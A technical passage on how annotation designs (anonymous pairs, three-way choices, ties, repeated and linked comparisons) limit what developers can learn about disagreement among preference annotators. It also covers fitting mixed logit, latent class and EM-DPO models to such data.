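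## Collecting comparisons that can reveal disagreement

Besides choosing which responses to compare, a developer decides whether to record who made each comparison, how many responses to show at once and which answers to allow. These decisions limit what the developer can learn about disagreement, however many comparisons they collect. The cheapest design collects anonymous comparisons, so nobody can tell which ones came from the same annotator. Ge, Halpern and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Social Choice with Few Queries*, note that this can leave a developer with a single bit of information per person.

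### What anonymous pairs leave out

Chidambaram, Seetharaman and Syrgkanis (2026), in *Direct Preference Optimization with Unobserved Preference Heterogeneity*, show that one such bit per person isn't enough to learn how tastes vary, even with infinitely many people. They use a mixed logit, in which coefficients differ from person to person. In their counterexample, half of the annotators have coefficients $b$ and the other half have $-b$. If two responses differ by $d$ in their features, the first half choose response 1 with probability $\sigma(b \cdot d)$ and the second half with probability $1 - \sigma(b \cdot d)$. The average over the two halves is 50% for every pair, whatever $b$ is. For example, if half the annotators have a coefficient of 2 on length and half have −2, their marks look exactly like those of people who don't care about length.

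A power series shows what is missing. Let $w_i$ be the coefficients of annotator $i$, and let two responses differ by $t$ units in the direction $d$. For small $t$, the share choosing response 1 is

$$\mathbb{E}_i\big[\sigma(t\, w_i \cdot d)\big] = \frac{1}{2} + \frac{t}{4}\,\mathbb{E}_i[w_i \cdot d] - \frac{t^3}{48}\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[(w_i \cdot d)^3\big] + \dots$$

Only odd powers of $w_i \cdot d$ appear, because the logistic curve is symmetric around 50%, so the average of $(w_i \cdot d)^2$, which a developer would need to calculate the variance of tastes, has no effect on the choice shares. Ge and colleagues also find that one comparison per person identifies the mean of the coefficients but not their second moment, in a model without noise where every annotator's coefficient vector has length 1.

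*Nonparametric estimation in random coefficients binary choice models* (Gautier and Kitamura, 2009) shows that, for a broad class of these models, choices can reveal only how many more people hold tastes $b$ than hold the opposite tastes $-b$, not how many hold either. Because hardly anybody prefers to pay more, economists can often assume that if some people hold $b$, nobody holds $-b$. The difference is then the number of people who hold $b$. Annotation has no price, so a developer would need some other feature, perhaps accuracy, that every annotator likes. The result also requires features that range over all possible values, which rules out bounded or discrete ones.

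The counterexample is a special case in another way. *On the identifiability of mixtures of ranking models* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) considers exactly two types of annotator, each with its own Bradley-Terry model. Five responses make ten pairs and so ten choice shares. The unknowns are four utility differences for each type and the relative size of the types, nine in all. The paper proves that with five or more responses, anonymous pairs determine both types except in a set of cases with measure zero, which includes two equally large types with opposite tastes. *Recent advances in the Bradley--Terry Model* (2026) calls this generic identifiability, as opposed to strict identifiability, which allows no exceptions.

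This is not much help in practice. A population close to one of the exceptions would still need an enormous sample, and real annotators don't come in exactly two types. The result also assumes the choice share for every pair is known, whereas a typical pair in reward data has only one label.

### Can anonymous pairs identify average utility?

Shirali and colleagues prove that no method can reliably rank responses by average utility from anonymous pairs. The previous section's example of two groups split 70/30 shows why. Response 1 gets 51.4% of the marks, although average utility favours response 2. Response 1 would get the same share if everybody favoured it by 0.06 in utility, so we could not distinguish the two populations, however many marks we collected on this pair.

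The power series seems to say the opposite, since its first term contains the average coefficient. Both results are correct, but they make different assumptions. Shirali and colleagues allow each annotator's utility for each response to be anything, so marks on one pair reveal nothing about utilities in another. In a linear logit, utility is a weighted sum of features. If the features vary continuously, a developer can compare responses that are closer and closer together and look at how fast the choice share moves away from 50%:

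$$\frac{d}{dt}\,\mathbb{E}_i\big[\sigma(t\, w_i \cdot d)\big]\Big|_{t=0} = \sigma'(0)\,\mathbb{E}_i[w_i \cdot d] = \frac{1}{4}\,\bar w \cdot d$$

The slope at zero is a quarter of the mean coefficient in the direction $d$. Measuring it in every direction gives the vector $\bar w$, provided annotators' tastes are unrelated to the pairs they see. Each logit coefficient is taste divided by noise, so $\bar w$ is an average of those ratios, and annotators who choose more erratically get less weight.

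The derivation requires near-identical pairs because each annotator's choice probability changes in proportion to their coefficient only when the difference between the options is small. At larger differences, annotators with strong preferences are already almost certain, so their choice probabilities barely change. The table shows this for a single feature on which 70% of annotators have a coefficient of 1 and 30% have −5, so the true mean is −0.8. The last column gives the number of comparisons at which the distance from 50% equals two standard errors.

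| Feature difference | Share choosing response 1 | Mean coefficient implied by the slope | Comparisons needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 49.8% | −0.80 | 250,000 |
| 0.1 | 48.1% | −0.77 | 2,700 |
| 0.5 | 45.8% | −0.33 | 580 |
| 1 | 51.4% | +0.05 | 5,300 |

Close pairs give the right answer but require very many comparisons, and pairs at a difference of 1 give the wrong sign. A reward model with thousands of features would need the same precision in thousands of directions.

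One of Shirali and colleagues' proofs explains why no fixed sample size is safe. Multiplying everybody's utilities by 100 and then making 99% of people indifferent leaves average utility unchanged in any population. But if everybody originally favoured response 1 by 1 unit, its share falls from 73% to 50.5%, and a factor larger than 100 can bring it arbitrarily close to 50%. In a linear logit, the slope at zero stays the same, but the developer has to compare responses about a hundred times more alike to detect it. Ge and colleagues can guarantee a reasonable sample size because their annotators all have coefficient vectors of the same length, so nobody can care a hundred times more than anyone else.

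Developers have also tended to discard close pairs. *On Extending Direct Preference Optimization to Accommodate Ties* (Chen, Yang and colleagues, 2024) reports that the Llama 3 team discarded pairs with similar responses before DPO training, and that the Qwen2 team kept only the most and least preferred of several responses. Two answers of similar quality can have very different features, so not every discarded pair was close in the sense needed here. Still, this filtering makes the slope at zero harder to estimate.

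### Choosing the best of three

Showing a third response supplies the missing second moment, even without recording who answered. Take the annotators with coefficients of 2 and −2 on length, and offer them a long, a medium and a short response with length scores of 1, 0 and −1. Every pair still splits evenly. In a three-way choice, however, both kinds of annotator choose the medium response with probability

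$$\frac{1}{e^{2} + 1 + e^{-2}} \approx 0.12$$

The long and short responses win 44% of the time each. If nobody cared about length, each response would win a third of the time. An annotator with a coefficient of $x$ picks the medium response with probability $1/(1 + e^x + e^{-x})$, which is approximately $1/3 - x^2/9$ when $x$ is small. This probability is the same for $x$ and $-x$, so opposite tastes no longer cancel, and we can estimate the average of $x^2$ from the medium response's average share.

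Fox, Kim and colleagues (2011), in *The random coefficients logit model is identified*, proved that choices can identify the entire distribution of coefficients without assuming that it has a particular shape, such as normal. Chidambaram and colleagues restate the theorem for reward learning. It requires the logit form, at least three responses, and features of each response that vary over some region around zero. This region can be small, whereas Gautier and Kitamura need an unlimited range. Annotators' tastes must be independent of the responses they see. The moments of the taste distribution must also not grow too fast (Carleman's condition), which ensures that only one distribution has those moments. Normal, uniform and exponential distributions all satisfy this condition.

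The independence condition can fail if people write their own prompts, since someone who asks about politics may also want a different kind of answer. The logit form matters too, because the medium response's low 12% share could come from differing tastes or from correlation between the random parts of utility. A pooled logit fitted to three-way choices also has problems. As with the slope at zero, a proof that relies on small feature differences gives little assurance about moderate samples.

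Chidambaram and colleagues tested the idea on simulated annotators, each with one of three personalities. Two of the personalities, each held by 30% of the annotators, had exactly opposite coefficients on five traits. Each annotator made one choice among short phrases describing a person, such as "act wild and crazy". Using either two-way or three-way choices, the researchers trained a separate language model for each annotator type their algorithm inferred. They then scored each personality by the model that suited it best.

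| Training data | First opposed type | Second opposed type | Remaining type |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-way choices, types inferred | 51.5% | 55.0% | 65.1% |
| Three-way choices, types inferred | 58.4% | 58.4% | 63.4% |
| Types known, much more data | 76.0% | 77.3% | 71.0% |

Three-way choices raised accuracy on test comparisons by 7 and 3 percentage points for the two opposed types and slightly lowered it for the remaining one. Part of the gain may come from the fact that choosing one of three options conveys more information than choosing one of two. Accuracy was still far below what the models reached when the researchers knew everyone's type, so a design that identifies the types in principle can still fall well short of that accuracy in practice.

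### Allowing ties and refusals

When a form requires a choice, annotators who see no difference between two responses still have to pick one. Saravanan, Salla and Kota (2026), in *What Does Disagreement Mean?*, list three populations that all produce an even split. In the first, everybody is equally unsure. In the second, half of the annotators firmly prefer each response. In the third, nobody has a preference and everybody chooses at random. A developer might average away the disagreement in the first case, train separate models in the second and rewrite the question in the third, but can't tell from anonymous forced choices which case applies.

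An option to abstain shows how many annotators have no preference to report. It gives one total for ties, refusals and responses that an annotator finds impossible to compare, unless the form has a separate button for each. It also doesn't show whether annotators who still disagree would give the same answers if asked again.

Under stronger assumptions, the same button provides more information. Chen and colleagues use a model that Rao and Kupper proposed in 1967, in which a judge declares a tie when the perceived difference is below a threshold $\alpha$. Response 1 then wins with probability $\sigma(x - \alpha)$ for an annotator whose utility difference is $x$. They assume that equally good responses tie half of the time, which gives $e^\alpha = 3$. Annotators who don't care about length would then tie on 50% of pairs that differ by one unit of length. Those with coefficients of 2 and −2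 would tie on only 25%, although their other marks would still split evenly. The rate of ties therefore distinguishes two populations that would look the same under forced choices.

A button for "much better" works in the same way. Ge and colleagues prove that one graded comparison per person, marking a preference as strong or weak, is enough to identify the whole distribution in their model. They note that many preference datasets already collect such grades. Their proof assumes that everyone has the same threshold for calling a preference strong. If some annotators press the button more readily than others, that difference will look like a difference in taste.

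### Asking the same person again

Repeating a comparison is the most direct way to separate firm disagreement from inconsistency. Score a mark for response 1 as +1 and a mark for response 2 as −1, and let $m_i$ be annotator $i$'s average mark if that person judged the pair many times. Saravanan and colleagues define persistent disagreement $\tau$ as the variance of $m_i$ across annotators. If an annotator's two marks, $Y^{(1)}$ and $Y^{(2)}$, are independent apart from sharing the same $m_i$, then

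$$\mathrm{Cov}\big(Y^{(1)}, Y^{(2)}\big) = \mathbb{E}_i[m_i^2] - \big(\mathbb{E}_i[m_i]\big)^2 = \tau$$

Two different annotators therefore disagree more often than one annotator disagrees with their own earlier answer, and the difference between the two rates is $\tau/2$.

For example, Ada from the first section picks the long response 73.1% of the time, and Ben picks it 26.9% of the time. If half the population is like Ada and half is like Ben, marks from two random people differ 50% of the time, while two marks from the same person differ with probability 2 × 0.731 × 0.269, or 39.3%. The gap is 10.7 percentage points, so most of the apparent disagreement between people here is inconsistency within them. As a check, $m_i$ is +0.462 for Ada and −0.462 for Ben, so its variance is 0.214, which is twice the gap.

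Repeating a comparison with the same annotator also shows whether a 73% share for response 1 reflects different preferences or errors. If 27% of people firmly prefer the other response, two annotators disagree 39% of the time, but nobody changes their answer when asked again. If everybody prefers response 1 and errs 27% of the time, two annotators still disagree 39% of the time, and each annotator also changes their answer 39% of the time.

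The main practical difficulty is memory. An annotator who remembers the first answer will tend to repeat it, which makes noise look like taste, so developers should separate the two showings. Precision is also a difficulty, because for the population of Adas and Bens, roughly 80 people would have to judge the same pair twice before the covariance reached two standard errors. A developer can instead repeat a few comparisons on many different pairs and estimate the average level of persistent disagreement. Saravanan and colleagues tested their estimators only on synthetic data, with 512 anonymous marks for every pair. In those tests, only the rule that combined repeats with an abstain option reliably distinguished their three situations.

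Linking two different comparisons by the same person reveals more about disagreement than repeating one comparison. Suppose half the annotators have a coefficient of 2 on length and half have −2. An annotator who picks the longer response once will then usually do so again. Annotators in this group pick the longer response both times in 39% of cases, compared with 25% for people who don't care about length. Ge and colleagues prove that two comparisons per person identify every moment of the taste distribution, if the developer can produce pairs that differ in any chosen direction. More comparisons per person would make the estimates more precise but aren't needed for identification.

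Shirali and colleagues use linked comparisons to estimate how much annotators' utility differences vary. They train a model to predict whether one person will choose response 1 in both of two comparisons. From its predictions for a repeated pair they calculate the variance of the choice probabilities, then convert it into a variance of utilities:

$$\mathrm{Var}_i(\Delta u_i) \approx \frac{\mathrm{Var}_i\big[\sigma(\Delta u_i)\big]}{\sigma'(m)^2}$$

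where $m$ is the average utility difference. This treats the logistic curve as a straight line around $m$, which works when annotators are similar. In the 70/30 example it gives 2.4, while the true variance is 7.56, so it understates disagreement most where there is most of it.

Identifying one person's coefficients requires a long series of comparisons from that person. Chidambaram and colleagues show that the comparisons must differ in as many independent directions as there are features. A 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model has 4,096 features, so each annotator would have to make at least 4,096 comparisons. Even this is too few, because their formula requires the probability of each choice, which a single recorded choice doesn't provide.

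### What choice surveys do differently

Economists who run stated-preference surveys often ask each respondent for about eight to sixteen choices, record who made them, and use the resulting panel data to estimate how coefficients vary across the population. They rarely try to estimate each respondent's coefficients separately. Annotators commonly judge far more pairs than these respondents do, so storing an anonymous identifier with each judgment would give developers panel data with little extra effort. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) observes that large preference datasets are often anonymous or have too few comparisons per person, and uses response times instead.

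Survey designers also choose the options instead of taking whatever is available. An efficient design selects the comparisons that estimate the coefficients most precisely. In a logit with one feature, the information from a comparison is proportional to $x^2 \sigma'(x)$, where $x$ is the utility difference. This is largest at $x \approx 2.4$, where the better option wins 92% of the time. When a pair is closer than this, the difference is too small to measure the coefficient well, and when it is more lopsided, the outcome is nearly certain in advance. To find such pairs, designers need rough estimates of the coefficients, which usually come from a pilot survey.

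This advice doesn't apply directly to annotators who disagree. The calculation assumes one set of coefficients, and in the 70/30 example the comparisons with large utility differences gave the wrong sign. A developer who wants to estimate the mean coefficient from anonymous pairs needs closer comparisons than an efficient design for a pooled logit would choose. Linked comparisons reduce this conflict because the design can account for differences in taste.

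Many choice surveys let respondents choose none of the options, because customers can leave a shop without buying anything and forcing a choice would exaggerate demand. The equivalent for annotation is a "neither is acceptable" button. This differs from a tie, since two answers can tie whether both are excellent or both are useless.

### What existing datasets record

The public version of Anthropic's helpfulness data contains the chosen and rejected conversations for each comparison but does not identify the annotator. It therefore has all the limits of anonymous pairs, and no later analysis can determine which choices came from the same annotator.

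PRISM, the source of the question about South Africa's president, does identify its 1,500 participants across about 8,000 conversations. At the start of each conversation, participants rated up to four responses from different models on a scale, so the dataset has panel data and a measure of preference strength. But participants wrote their own prompts, and two people seldom judged the same responses. This makes it hard to compare disagreement between people with each person's own inconsistency, and makes it less plausible that tastes are independent of the responses shown.

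Meta's Community Alignment dataset comes closest to the data that the identification results require. It contains nearly 200,000 choices among four responses, made by identified annotators in five countries, and many annotators answered some of the same prompts. Meta deliberately made the four responses express different values, because ordinary samples from a language model differed too little in their values to reveal which ones annotators prefer.

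Even an ideal design would not show why people differ. *Diverging Preferences*, by Michael Zhang and colleagues and cited by Saravanan and colleagues, examined real preference datasets and traced disagreement to unclear tasks, response style and refusals more than to annotators' mistakes. An annotator who consistently reads "summarise this" as a request for one sentence will give the same answer twice, and so will one who prefers brevity. Both would appear as persistent disagreement in repeated marks, although clearer instructions might remove the first annotator's disagreement.

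The table lists the designs roughly from cheapest to richest.

| Design | What unlimited data would identify | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous pairs, any utilities | The choice share for each pair | Average utility can have either sign |
| Anonymous pairs, linear logit | The mean coefficients | Needs near-identical pairs; no variance of tastes |
| Anonymous pairs, exactly two types | Both types, if there are at least five responses | Fails in special cases, such as equally large types with opposite tastes |
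| Pairs with an abstain option | The share of annotators with no preference to report | Combines ties with refusals |
| Pairs with a strong or weak grade | The distribution of tastes in Ge and colleagues' model | Everyone must mean the same by "strong" |
| Anonymous choices among three | The distribution of coefficients in a mixed logit | Needs the logit form and tastes unrelated to the responses shown |
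| The same pair twice per person | Persistent disagreement on that pair | Annotators may remember their first answer |
| Two different pairs per person | The distribution of tastes in Ge and colleagues' model | Needs pairs that differ in every direction |
| Many pairs per person | Each person's own coefficients | Needs at least as many comparisons as features |

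## Modelling differences in taste

If a dataset records which annotator made each comparison, a developer can estimate how tastes vary and what each annotator probably wants. Economists do this with a mixed logit, a logit whose coefficients vary across people according to an estimated distribution. They developed it for products with a few attributes, whereas a reward model has thousands of features.

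### Averaging over tastes

Let $L(y; w)$ be the logit probability that a person with coefficients $w$ makes choice $y$. The density $g(w \mid \theta)$ describes how coefficients vary across the population, and $\theta$ usually contains their means and variances. The analyst doesn't know any one person's coefficients, so the model averages over all the possible ones:

$$P(y \mid \theta) = \int L(y; w)\, g(w \mid \theta)\, dw$$

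With panel data, annotator $i$ makes $T$ choices $y_{i1}, \dots, y_{iT}$ with the same coefficients, so the product over choices goes inside the integral:

$$P(y_{i1}, \dots, y_{iT} \mid \theta) = \int \prod_{t=1}^{T} L(y_{it}; w)\, g(w \mid \theta)\, dw$$

The panel formula multiplies the probabilities of an annotator's choices before averaging over tastes, and this order affects the result. In the earlier population with coefficients of 2 and −2 on length, the formula gives a 39.5% chance that an annotator picks the longer response twice. Averaging each choice separately and then multiplying would give 25%, which misses the difference in tastes.

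The formula also assumes that a person's tastes stay the same. Revelt and Train (1999), in *Customer-Specific Taste Parameters and Mixed Logit*, considered this reasonable because their respondents answered every question in one sitting. Annotators may work for weeks, and their standards could drift over that time.

The integral usually has no exact formula, so economists approximate it by simulation:

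1. For each annotator, draw $R$ coefficient vectors $w_{ir}$ from $g$, using a first guess at $\theta$.
2. For each draw, multiply the logit probabilities of all the choices that the annotator made.
3. Average these products over the draws.
4. Add up the logarithms of the averages across annotators, and adjust $\theta$ to increase the total.

The quantity to maximise is therefore

$$\sum_i \log\left[\frac{1}{R}\sum_{r=1}^{R} \prod_{t=1}^{T} L(y_{it}; w_{ir})\right]$$

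The analyst uses the same underlying random numbers for every value of $\theta$, since drawing new ones each time would make the total jump about. The simulated probability is right on average, but its logarithm is too low on average. McFadden and Train (2000), in *Mixed MNL Models for Discrete Response*, note that this bias vanishes in large samples if the number of draws grows faster than the square root of the number of people, but warn that moderate samples probably need many more draws than that. In a study of 4,654 people choosing between cars, they used 250 draws per person, while the square root of the sample size is about 68. With only 50 draws, the standard error for one of the varying coefficients was 1.03 instead of 0.72.

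### Choosing the shape of the distribution

Most analysts assume that coefficients follow a normal distribution. Train (2003), in *Individual-Level Parameters*, gives the example of anglers choosing between fishing sites. The coefficient on having a campground nearby had an estimated mean of 0.116 and a standard deviation of 1.655 across anglers, which implies that 47% of anglers dislike campgrounds and 53% like them. These percentages depend on the assumed normal distribution as well as the data. Kim, Menzefricke and Feinberg (2004) point out that tastes may cluster around several peaks, which a single normal distribution would miss.

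A normal distribution also implies that some people dislike features everybody should want. A lognormal distribution rules this out, but its long tail gives some people implausibly strong tastes.

Revelt and Train modelled households' choices between electricity suppliers using four combinations of distributions for the taste coefficients. The average coefficients were similar in all four, but the estimated share of customers with tastes above or below a given level varied. The shape of the distribution therefore matters less to a developer who only needs average utility than to one who wants to know how many annotators object to something.

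They also kept the price coefficient the same for everyone, partly because mixed logits tend to become unstable when every coefficient can vary. Annotation has no price, so a developer would need another reason to hold some coefficient fixed.

### What the approximation theorem promises

McFadden and Train proved that a mixed logit can approximate the choice probabilities of any random utility model as closely as one likes, given suitable variables and a suitable distribution of coefficients. The proof requires mild conditions, which are that the features are bounded, utility changes continuously with them, and exact ties have zero probability.

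The proof replaces the true utility function with a polynomial that has random coefficients, then adds a small Gumbel error to each option. For any fixed draw of the coefficients, the model is an ordinary logit. The random coefficients capture correlation between options, such as Ben's liking for both short responses in the first section.

This result establishes that an approximating model exists, but not which variables to include, which distribution to use or how many terms are enough. McFadden and Train add that the data may not identify the model's parameters. Even a close fit doesn't show that people's tastes follow the estimated distribution, since random coefficients can also absorb correlated errors unrelated to taste.

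The choice of variables can limit which preferences a model can represent. *Approximating Choice Data by Discrete Choice Models* (2026) gives a necessary condition for a model with random coefficients to match any random utility model on every subset of a fixed list of options. No option's features may be a weighted combination of the other options' features, with weights that add up to one. The number of features must therefore be at least the number of options minus one. In an application to DVD sales, four products had only two recorded characteristics, and a mixed logit that was linear in those characteristics could not produce half of the 24 possible rankings of the products. Whatever distribution of tastes the analyst chose, such a model could not predict much switching from product 1 to product 3.

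### Sorting people into classes

A latent class model is a mixed logit in which the population consists of a few unobserved groups. Class $c$ makes up a share $s_c$ of the population and has coefficients $w_c$, so the integral becomes a sum:

$$P(y_{i1}, \dots, y_{iT}) = \sum_{c} s_c \prod_{t=1}^{T} L(y_{it}; w_c)$$

If the analyst knew which class each person belonged to, they could fit an ordinary logit to each class. The expectation-maximisation (EM) algorithm handles unknown class memberships by alternating between two steps, which Train (2008) sets out for the logit in *EM algorithms for nonparametric estimation of mixing distributions*.

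**The expectation step** uses Bayes' rule to calculate the probability that each person belongs to each class, given the current estimates:

$$h_{ic} = \frac{s_c \prod_t L(y_{it}; w_c)}{\sum_{k} s_k \prod_t L(y_{it}; w_k)}$$

Suppose there are two equally large classes, A and B, and an annotator has made three choices. Class A's coefficients give these choices probabilities of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.9, and class B's give them 0.4, 0.5 and 0.3. The products are 0.504 for A and 0.060 for B. The shares are equal and cancel, so the probability of class A is

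$$\frac{0.504}{0.504 + 0.060} \approx 0.89$$

Together the three choices favour class A by 8.4 to 1, though none is decisive alone. If class A made up only 20% of the population, they would give it a probability of 0.68.

**The maximisation step** sets the new share of each class to the average of its membership probabilities across people. It then fits one logit per class to everybody's choices, weighting each person by their probability of belonging to that class. This annotator's three choices each have a weight of 0.89 in the logit for A and 0.11 in the logit for B.

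The two steps repeat until the estimates stop changing. The result may be only a local maximum, which no small change improves even though a better solution exists elsewhere, so Train recommends trying several starting points. If the classes start with identical coefficients, every person has the same membership probabilities and the classes never separate. To avoid this, Train splits the sample into arbitrary parts, fits a separate logit to each, and uses the estimates as starting values.

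Train applied this to 508 Californians, who each ranked a conventional car and two alternative-fuel cars in up to ten rounds. The cars differed in seven variables. One class, a quarter of the respondents, strongly preferred the conventional car even when the alternatives had the same attributes, while every other class leaned towards the alternatives or was nearly indifferent. Another class cared far more about the purchase price than the rest did.

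Analysts often choose the number of classes using the Akaike or Bayesian information criterion (AIC or BIC). Both fall as fit improves and rise with each extra parameter, BIC more steeply, so lower values are better. The AIC and BIC for the normal mixed logit in this table follow from its log-likelihood and 14 parameters.

| Model of car choice | Parameters | Log-likelihood | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
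| One logit for everybody | 7 | −7,885 | 15,783 | 15,813 |
| Mixed logit, independent normal coefficients | 14 | −6,318 | 12,664 | 12,723 |
| 8 classes | 63 | −6,254 | 12,634 | 12,900 |
| 25 classes | 199 | −5,991 | 12,379 | 13,221 |
| 30 classes | 239 | −5,953 | 12,385 | 13,396 |

Among the latent class models that Train fitted, the one with 25 classes has the best AIC and the one with 8 has the best BIC. The normal mixed logit has a better BIC than both. The data clearly show that tastes differ, since every alternative to a single logit fits far better, but they don't determine how many kinds of person there are.

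Class numbers are arbitrary, so two runs can number the same groups differently. This is called label switching, and it makes statements about "class 1" unreliable. When Train re-estimated the model on resampled data, the purchase-price coefficient of class 1 had a standard error of 7.0 around an estimate of −2.4. The average of that coefficient across all classes, which doesn't depend on the numbering, had a standard error of 0.5 around −3.7. A developer who stores a class number for each annotator has to match old classes to new ones after every re-estimation.

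### Inferring one person's tastes

Bayes' rule works in the same way when tastes vary continuously. If $y_i$ stands for all of person $i$'s choices, the density of that person's coefficients is

$$h(w \mid y_i, \theta) = \frac{\prod_t L(y_{it}; w)\, g(w \mid \theta)}{P(y_i \mid \theta)}$$

The population distribution serves as the starting belief about a person's coefficients, and the person's choices revise it. Revelt and Train calculate the mean of the revised distribution by simulation. They draw coefficients from the population distribution, weight each draw by the probability of the person's actual choices under those coefficients, and take the weighted average.

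To see how much a few choices reveal, they simulated customers who chose among three options with four attributes. Tastes for two of the attributes had a variance of 1.

| Choices observed per person | Average error in a coefficient |
|---|---|
| 0 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.72 |
| 10 | 0.45 |
| 20 | 0.35 |
| 50 | 0.25 |

The gains diminish quickly. For one of these customers, ten choices reduced the variance of each coefficient from 1 to 0.33. If the distributions are roughly normal, the estimate is close to a weighted average:

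$$\hat w_i \approx \frac{\omega^2}{\omega^2 + s^2}\, \tilde w_i + \frac{s^2}{\omega^2 + s^2}\, \bar w$$

where $\tilde w_i$ is the estimate from the person's own choices, $s^2$ is its variance, $\bar w$ is the population mean and $\omega^2$ is the variance of tastes. A reduction from 1 to 0.33 corresponds to $s^2 = 0.5$. The customer's own choices then have a weight of two thirds and the population mean has one third.

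Revelt and Train also tested the method on real customers, each of whom had made 8 to 12 choices between electricity suppliers. They held back each customer's last choice and predicted it from the others. With the population distribution alone, the model gave the supplier the customer picked an average probability of 0.35. Adding the customer's earlier choices raised this to 0.50. The prediction improved for 260 of 361 customers and got worse for the rest. One possible reason it got worse for some is that the survey deliberately made each choice different from the others, so the last one could involve a trade-off the customer hadn't faced before.

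Marketing researchers usually make such estimates with hierarchical Bayes. Allenby, Rossi and McCulloch (2005), in *Hierarchical Bayes Models*, describe it as a combination of one model for how each person chooses and another for how people differ. To estimate both together in a mixed logit, a computer randomly draws each person's coefficients given that person's choices and the current population distribution, then draws the population's mean and variance given everybody's coefficients, and repeats this thousands of times. The spread of the draws measures the uncertainty about both the individuals and the population.

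Sharing information across people matters because each person will answer only a limited number of questions. Allenby and Rossi, in *Hierarchical Bayes Model*, report that respondents in product surveys often tire after 15 to 20 answers. In Revelt and Train's simulation, that many choices still left an average error of at least 0.35, even though only two coefficients varied across people.

### Training a language model for each class

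When reward-learning methods first separated annotators into groups, they assigned each annotator to a single group. Chidambaram and colleagues describe two of these methods, both from 2024, as hard clustering. One is *MaxMin-RLHF*, in which Chakraborty and colleagues fit a reward model for each group and train the policy to raise the lowest of the groups' rewards. The other is Park and colleagues' *RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation*.

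Hard assignment treats an 89% probability of belonging to class A as certainty. With few choices per person, it can produce groups where none exist. Suppose that nobody cares about length, and that each annotator judges three pairs of responses that differ only in length. If an analyst groups together everyone who picked the longer response at least twice, that group will have picked it 75% of the time and the remaining annotators 25%. Fitted logits would give the two groups length coefficients of 1.1 and −1.1, and reassigning each person to the better-fitting group would change nothing. Starting from the same split, the EM algorithm lowers the first group's estimated rate from 75% to 68% in one round. With enough annotators, the estimate continues slowly towards 50%.

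Chidambaram and colleagues train language models directly with EM-DPO, which combines the EM algorithm with direct preference optimisation (DPO), so each policy defines its own implicit reward. The method has one policy $\pi_c$ for each class and works as follows.

1. Start with a policy and a population share for each class.
2. For each of an annotator's comparisons, calculate the probability that class $c$ would have made the same choice:

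$$P_c(y_w \text{ beats } y_l) = \sigma\!\left(\beta \log \frac{\pi_c(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{\pi_c(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right)$$

3. Multiply these probabilities over the annotator's comparisons and apply Bayes' rule, as in the expectation step above.
4. Set each class's share to its average membership probability.
5. Train each class's policy by DPO on all the comparisons, weighting each one by the probability that its annotator belongs to the class.
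6. Repeat from step 2 with the new policies.

The published pseudocode omits $\beta$ from step 2, although the derivation includes it. Chidambaram and colleagues set $\beta$ to 0.1, so omitting it would make the implicit reward differences ten times as large and push the class probabilities far too close to 0 or 1. The pseudocode also starts every class with an identical copy of the reference policy and an equal share, so nothing would distinguish the classes. In their experiments, the researchers avoided this by taking the starting classes from K-means, a simpler clustering method.

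Step 3 ignores which prompts an annotator saw. This is correct if annotators of every class see the same mix of prompts, but they may not in a dataset like PRISM, where people wrote their own prompts.

### How well EM-DPO recovers groups

In one experiment, Chidambaram and colleagues used opinion polls from four countries to simulate 1,500 people, 15% from Britain, 20% from Indonesia, 30% from Mexico and 35% from Pakistan. Each person answered 32 questions, with answers drawn at random from their country's poll results. The researchers paired each preferred answer with a random alternative, which gave 48,000 comparisons. The base model was Mistral 7B, and EM-DPO had four classes. The table shows accuracy on test comparisons.

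| Method | Britain | Indonesia | Mexico | Pakistan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One DPO model for everybody | 68.1% | 73.2% | 75.4% | 75.4% |
| K-means, two models | 70.2% | 71.8% | 74.7% | 76.5% |
| EM-DPO, four models | 71.0% | 71.5% | 74.7% | 76.7% |
| Countries known, one model each | 70.3% | 74.0% | 73.8% | 77.9% |

EM-DPO improved accuracy by about 3 percentage points for the British and about 1 for the Pakistanis, but lowered it for the other two countries. Weighted by group size, the gain over a single model was only 0.3 points. This was partly because there was little to gain. Even separate models for known countries gained just 0.9 points, because the simulated people from any one country disagreed a good deal with each other.

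EM-DPO did much better on the reward margin, the average difference in implicit reward between the preferred answer and the other. Its margins were 29% to 39% larger than a single model's, and larger than those of models trained with the countries known. Chidambaram and colleagues suggest that EM-DPO found structure within the countries. But a margin also grows when a model becomes more confident without ranking more answers correctly, and the accuracies fit that explanation better.

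The scoring was also generous, because for each country the researchers used whichever of the models had the highest margin on that country's test data. This shows whether a suitable model existed, but not whether the method would give an individual user the right one.

The experiment with three simulated personalities, described in the previous section, was harder because each annotator made only one choice, which left the expectation step with very little data on each annotator. A single DPO model scored 53% and 51% on the two opposed personalities, below EM-DPO with three-way choices, but scored about 3 points higher than EM-DPO on the third.

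### One model per class is expensive

Train's latent class models took about a minute and a half per class on an ordinary office computer in 2007. Chidambaram and colleagues needed about 15 minutes for one DPO run on eight H100 processors, with a fairly small model and dataset. If every class needs its own run in each round, four classes and five rounds would take about five hours. Memory use grows in proportion to the number of classes, and computing time grows at least as fast.

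Training a network for each class also weakens the algorithm. An ordinary logit's likelihood has only one maximum, so in Train's version the computer solves each maximisation step exactly. Training a language model has no such guarantee, and EM-DPO makes only one pass through the data in each round. Chidambaram and colleagues acknowledge that the outcome depends on the starting point. To find out how much, a developer would have to repeat the whole procedure from several starting points, which would multiply the computation again.

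An alternative that takes less compute is to train one network, freeze it, and give each class only its own final layer. The maximisation step is then a set of weighted logistic regressions, as in Train's study, which makes it practical to try many starting points. However, the network is trained on all annotators' pooled comparisons, so it may not preserve features on which their tastes cancel out.

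Information criteria are little help in choosing the number of classes, even in this less demanding version. In the opinion experiment, each further class would add 4,097 parameters, one for its share and 4,096 for the features of Mistral 7B. With 1,500 annotators, another class would improve BIC only if it raised the log-likelihood by about 15,000. Guessing all 48,000 choices at random gives a log-likelihood of −33,271 and predicting them all with certainty gives 0, so BIC could never support more than two additional classes, however different the annotators were.

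Chidambaram and colleagues instead compared different numbers of classes on held-out data. Accuracy showed no trend, so they relied on reward margins and chose four classes for both experiments, although one of the simulated populations had only three types. Extra classes don't harm predictions if they split a real group into similar halves, but they do matter if a developer interprets the classes as groups of people or gives each one equal weight.

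### Thousands of features and a handful of choices

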